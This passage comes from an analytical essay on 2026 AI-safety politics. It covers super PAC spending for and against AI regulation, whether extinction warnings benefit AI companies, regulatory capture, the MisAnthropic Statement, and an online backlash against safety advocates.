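| | Lighter regulation | Stronger regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Committees that spent the money | Think Big, American Mission | Jobs and Democracy, Defending Our Values |
| Spent supporting candidates | $27.9m | $25.3m |
| Spent opposing candidates | $8.2m | $1.4m |
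| Total | $36.0m | $26.8m |
| Spent on Alex Bores, New York | $8.2m against | $15.0m for |

The first total is too low because it leaves out Building the Future, a Leading the Future committee that supports data centres. That committee spent $2.5 million, according to a tracker by Citation Needed. Including it brings the network's spending to $38.5 million, about 44% more than the $26.8 million on the other side.

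Other safety groups spent money too. A broader count of $79 million across 68 seats appears in Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. That leaves $13.7 million that neither network's main committees account for:

$79.0 million − $38.5 million − $26.8 million = $13.7 million

If all of it came from the safety side, that side would have spent slightly more, $40.5 million to $38.5 million. In June, Fortune (2026) reported totals compiled by the newsletter Transformer that had safety groups ahead by nearly $28 million to $22 million. In October, *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) put safety groups' spending at $48 million, but that included gifts from individual donors. The industry's opponents clearly had money to spend, and which side spent more depends on who is counted.

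The largest known donor to the safety side is an AI company, Anthropic. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic barred Public First's non-profit arm from spending the company's gifts on elections. This restriction is weaker than it appears, because the gifts can fund other work and free up the group's remaining money for elections. By Koltai's figures, the non-profit arm passed at least $24.3 million to super PACs. It doesn't have to name its donors, so outsiders can't tell whose money that was.

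Leading the Future's money is also hard to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), summarising Sledge's article, says the network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

Election adverts did little to spread warnings about AI, because many of them didn't mention it. Leading the Future funded an advert in Utah praising a Democrat who "fought back against MAGA" and another in Texas calling a Republican a "MAGA warrior". Public First's committees likewise praised or attacked Trump depending on the audience.

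The spending did not reliably buy results either. Bores, who had helped write New York's AI safety law, lost his primary to Micah Lasher despite $15 million in support. Leading the Future had spent $8.2 million to defeat Bores. But Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, point out that Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

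MIRI and FLI are not among the committees in either network. As public charities, they cannot legally campaign for or against candidates. The election money is good evidence that Anthropic and OpenAI's president want influence over the law, but it is not evidence of what MIRI or FLI want.

### Is doom good for business?

A company that says its product could end the world is also saying the product is extraordinarily powerful, and investors may care more about the power than the danger. Marx (2026) argues in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* that stories of rogue AI agents win press coverage and impress potential investors.

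Some of the best evidence that AI companies gain from the warnings comes from FLI's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), which is about AI that builds better AI. In 2023 Anthropic warned publicly that using advanced AI in AI research could speed up catastrophic risks. The same year, a leaked presentation showed it pitching investors a "next-gen algorithm for AI self-teaching". In its 2026 filing for a stock market listing, Anthropic says that its model Claude writes over 90% of the company's code. Anthropic has therefore presented much the same ability both as a danger to humanity and as a reason to invest.

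This doesn't show that the warning is insincere, since a company can believe its product is both valuable and dangerous. Some statements by Anthropic's own staff also don't fit the marketing theory. Evan Hubinger, who worked at MIRI before he joined Anthropic and now leads its alignment science team, publicly backed Coxon. He put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10% and said Anthropic had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligence. An investor might like to hear that a product is powerful, but hardly that its makers don't know how to control it. *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) mentions that AI shares fell during the September warnings, but the warnings may not have been the cause.

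Companies might also gain through regulatory capture, in which rules end up serving the companies they were meant to restrain. Suppose a new law requires every AI developer to spend $20 million a year on safety tests and audits. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year, but half of revenue for a start-up that takes in $40 million. The large company might welcome the law because it would drive out smaller rivals.

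The economist Bruce Yandle called this kind of alliance "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers liked the same laws because they sold more illegal alcohol when the shops were shut. The Baptists didn't have to be dishonest, or even know that the bootleggers benefited. Similarly, an AI company could profit from MIRI's warnings even if everyone at MIRI meant them.

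The suspicion goes back at least to 2023, when hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that AI posed a risk of extinction. According to an article quoted by fromjason.xyz, the statement followed a tour in which technology executives called for limited regulation, and several researchers thought the companies' proposals were weak and self-serving. More recently, FLI has accused Anthropic of refusing to support a California safety bill until legislators removed key provisions, and of drafting a federal bill that would weaken state laws.

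The institutes have real ties to the AI companies. Tallinn, who co-founded FLI and helps fund MIRI, led an early investment round in Anthropic. Moskovitz, MIRI's largest recent donor, was another early investor. Musk gave FLI its first big gift in 2015, the year he helped found OpenAI. He signed FLI's pause letter about four months before he announced xAI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, was one of the advisers who judged MIRI's papers for Open Philanthropy in 2016.

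Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) values Anthropic and OpenAI at close to $1 trillion each. If Tallinn and Moskovitz have kept their stakes, they and the causes they fund have a great deal to gain from Anthropic's success. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now warns about AI, told the Post that safety advocates aren't raising the alarm to help the companies. But he also saw "a real risk" that many were too cozy with the companies and too reluctant to propose anything that would hurt them much.

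### Asking for a halt

The international halt that MIRI wants and the ban on superintelligence that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2025 would both badly hurt the AI companies, which investors value largely for what they may build next. By Campaign Legal Center's figures, the American AI market took in about $41 billion in 2025 and, by some measures, more than $100 billion in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic together would therefore be worth nearly 20 times a year's revenue for the entire market. Investors would not pay that much if they expected governments to forbid the next generation of models.

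A halt could suit the leading companies, as a sceptic might argue, but only if it also stopped the companies behind them from catching up. Suppose the best model scores 100 on some test of ability, a rival's scores 90, and a new law forbids anything above 100. The rival can still improve by 10 points, while the leader cannot improve at all. The leader would lose its advantage, and the two would have to compete on price.

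In November 2026, ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing, *The MisAnthropic Statement* accused the company of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while it weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for "self-serving regulation". Soares signed it, as did Tegmark and Aguirre, the chair and chief executive of FLI. Leaders of MIRI and FLI have thus accused Anthropic of the same marketing and regulatory capture that critics say they assist.

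Signing a statement is easy, but this one was meant to put off investors in Anthropic, which two of the institutes' most important donors had backed. Soares and Tegmark probably wouldn't have signed if those donors were paying them to promote the company. They may still go easier on their donors in other ways nobody can see.

The other signatories are an odd mixture. They include Pinker and Torres, who have both criticised the people who warn about extinction, and Guillaume Verdon, who promotes faster AI development under the name Beff Jezos. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI who now runs another AI company, also signed and might gain if Anthropic does badly. The published contact addresses belong to the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit behind the 2023 extinction statement. *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (Center for AI Safety, 2026) describes the signatories as a "rare coalition".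 They could agree partly because the statement doesn't mention extinction or ask for a halt.

Soares went further the next day in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, a LessWrong post under his username (So8res, 2026). He considered the defence that someone will build superintelligence anyway, so it had better be the most careful company. He wasn't sure whether that could justify joining the race, but he argued that anyone who does join has an even greater duty to do everything possible to change the situation that makes racing seem necessary. He complained that Amodei had changed the subject when asked on television whether he believed AI could kill everyone.

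Future of Life Institute's *Statement from Max Tegmark on the Department of War’s ultimatum* (2026), issued in February, also commended Anthropic for refusing a US government ultimatum over autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In July FLI's index gave Anthropic the highest mark of nine companies and gave Musk's xAI a failing one. By November Tegmark was calling Anthropic "the most guilty" company over self-improving AI. These judgements are compatible, since a company can be more careful than its rivals and still be leading a dangerous race. On this record, FLI doesn't look like a front for either Anthropic or Musk.

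FLI was careless again in announcing the MisAnthropic Statement. It quoted a call to "curb Anthropic's political influence" as part of the text, but the published version, which FLI's leaders had signed, does not contain those words. It also wrote that "experts agree" the race to self-improving AI will rapidly create systems nobody can control, but the surveys of researchers and the International AI Safety Report both show wide disagreement about that.

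### The backlash against Coxon

Coxon's resignation quickly changed the politics of AI risk. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell" within about two days, and Bernie Sanders worked on a bill to pause AI development. Musk and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed finding ways to slow the most advanced work. Then many accounts on X began attacking the people giving the warnings.

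For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) used AI tools to help search X by keyword, collect more than 10,000 posts and identify dozens of accounts that were spreading hostile claims. The posts fell into nine lines of attack, including claims that effective altruism is a "doomer cult", that AI safety is tied to the "woke left" and that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary, as well as attacks on METR, the non-profit that tests AI models. These arguments were already around, but each became much more frequent just after Coxon resigned.

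Many of the busiest accounts belonged to people or groups with an interest in the outcome. They included the White House, Andreessen Horowitz, Leading the Future and two other groups that campaign against regulation, Innovation Council Action and Alliance for the Future. Johnston also lists the podcast *All-In*, which has links to the White House. Its co-host Sacks blamed distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" and has since launched an AI super PAC. President Trump called fears of AI taking over the world "a HOAX".

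Other critics had no known ties to the industry. Johnston names the technology commentator Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, who calls himself the "Health Ranger". On the left, Jim Stewartson dismissed the fears as industry hype, which is nearly the opposite of what Leading the Future wants people to believe.

Johnston is also an interested party, as the founder of The Midas Project, which campaigns over the conduct of AI companies, and a signatory of the MisAnthropic Statement. This doesn't make the analysis wrong, and anyone can look up who funds Leading the Future. But the method can't show that somebody organised the backlash. A search for hostile posts will find hostile accounts, and a sudden increase after a post with more than 100 million views could easily be spontaneous, because people who make their living from AI may resent being told that it will kill everyone.

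Johnston concedes that the well-funded groups warning about AI also deserve scepticism, and concludes that the accusation of running a paid campaign fits both the accusers and their targets. That is about right for the organised groups. Leading the Future exists to influence AI law, and some of its donors have far more at stake than anyone at MIRI. Its claims about AI safety deserve the same scepticism as any other paid advocate's, but its motives can't show that the warnings are true.

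Accusers have sometimes gone beyond questioning motives and blamed the warnings for violence. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, who helped found Leading the Future, blamed rhetoric from "doomers" after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home. A Substack account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. If the account is genuine, the book may have influenced a violent person. That would give Yudkowsky and Soares reason to choose their words carefully, but it wouldn't show that their warning is false, because a true warning could have the same effect.

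### Critics without industry money

The accusation of taking industry money doesn't fit many of the people who care most about AI's present harms. Lennard writes for The Intercept, which has investigated the AI super PACs, and Marx hosts a podcast called *Tech Won't Save Us*. Both want AI companies restrained. They may have readers and subscribers to please, like anyone who writes for a living, but nobody has shown that an AI company pays either of them.

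Lennard argues that, whether or not the executives are sincere, talk of extinction is "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms". She finds it suspicious that they joined the warnings in September 2026, just as people across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and AI in classrooms. An executive who promises to prevent the apocalypse can sound responsible without saying anything about polluted water or surveillance.

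This is a better argument against the executives than against MIRI or FLI. A company loses very little by vaguely promising to slow down some day, but it would lose a lot under the laws that MIRI and FLI want. Still, the institutes can't control who repeats their warnings, and an executive who talks about extinction to avoid a question about pollution is using an argument that the institutes spent years making respectable.

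Merve Hickok, who runs the non-profit Center for AI & Digital Policy, told the Post that the money going to the two opposing camps had polarised the field. As a result, Hickok said, policymakers now treated AI safety as something to embrace or resist, at a time when AI's effects on civil rights needed more attention. Even an honest and accurate warning could do this kind of damage if it turned every question about AI into a choice between those camps.

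Some evidence suggests that concerns about extinction and present harms can also reinforce each other. FLI persuaded labour unions and a conservative think tank to endorse a declaration that calls for "Accountability for AI companies" as well as "Keeping Humans In Charge". Public attention to present harms didn't vanish after Coxon resigned. In October eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI over alleged harm to children, and in November voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Nobody can say whether there would have been more such action if fewer people had been talking about extinction.
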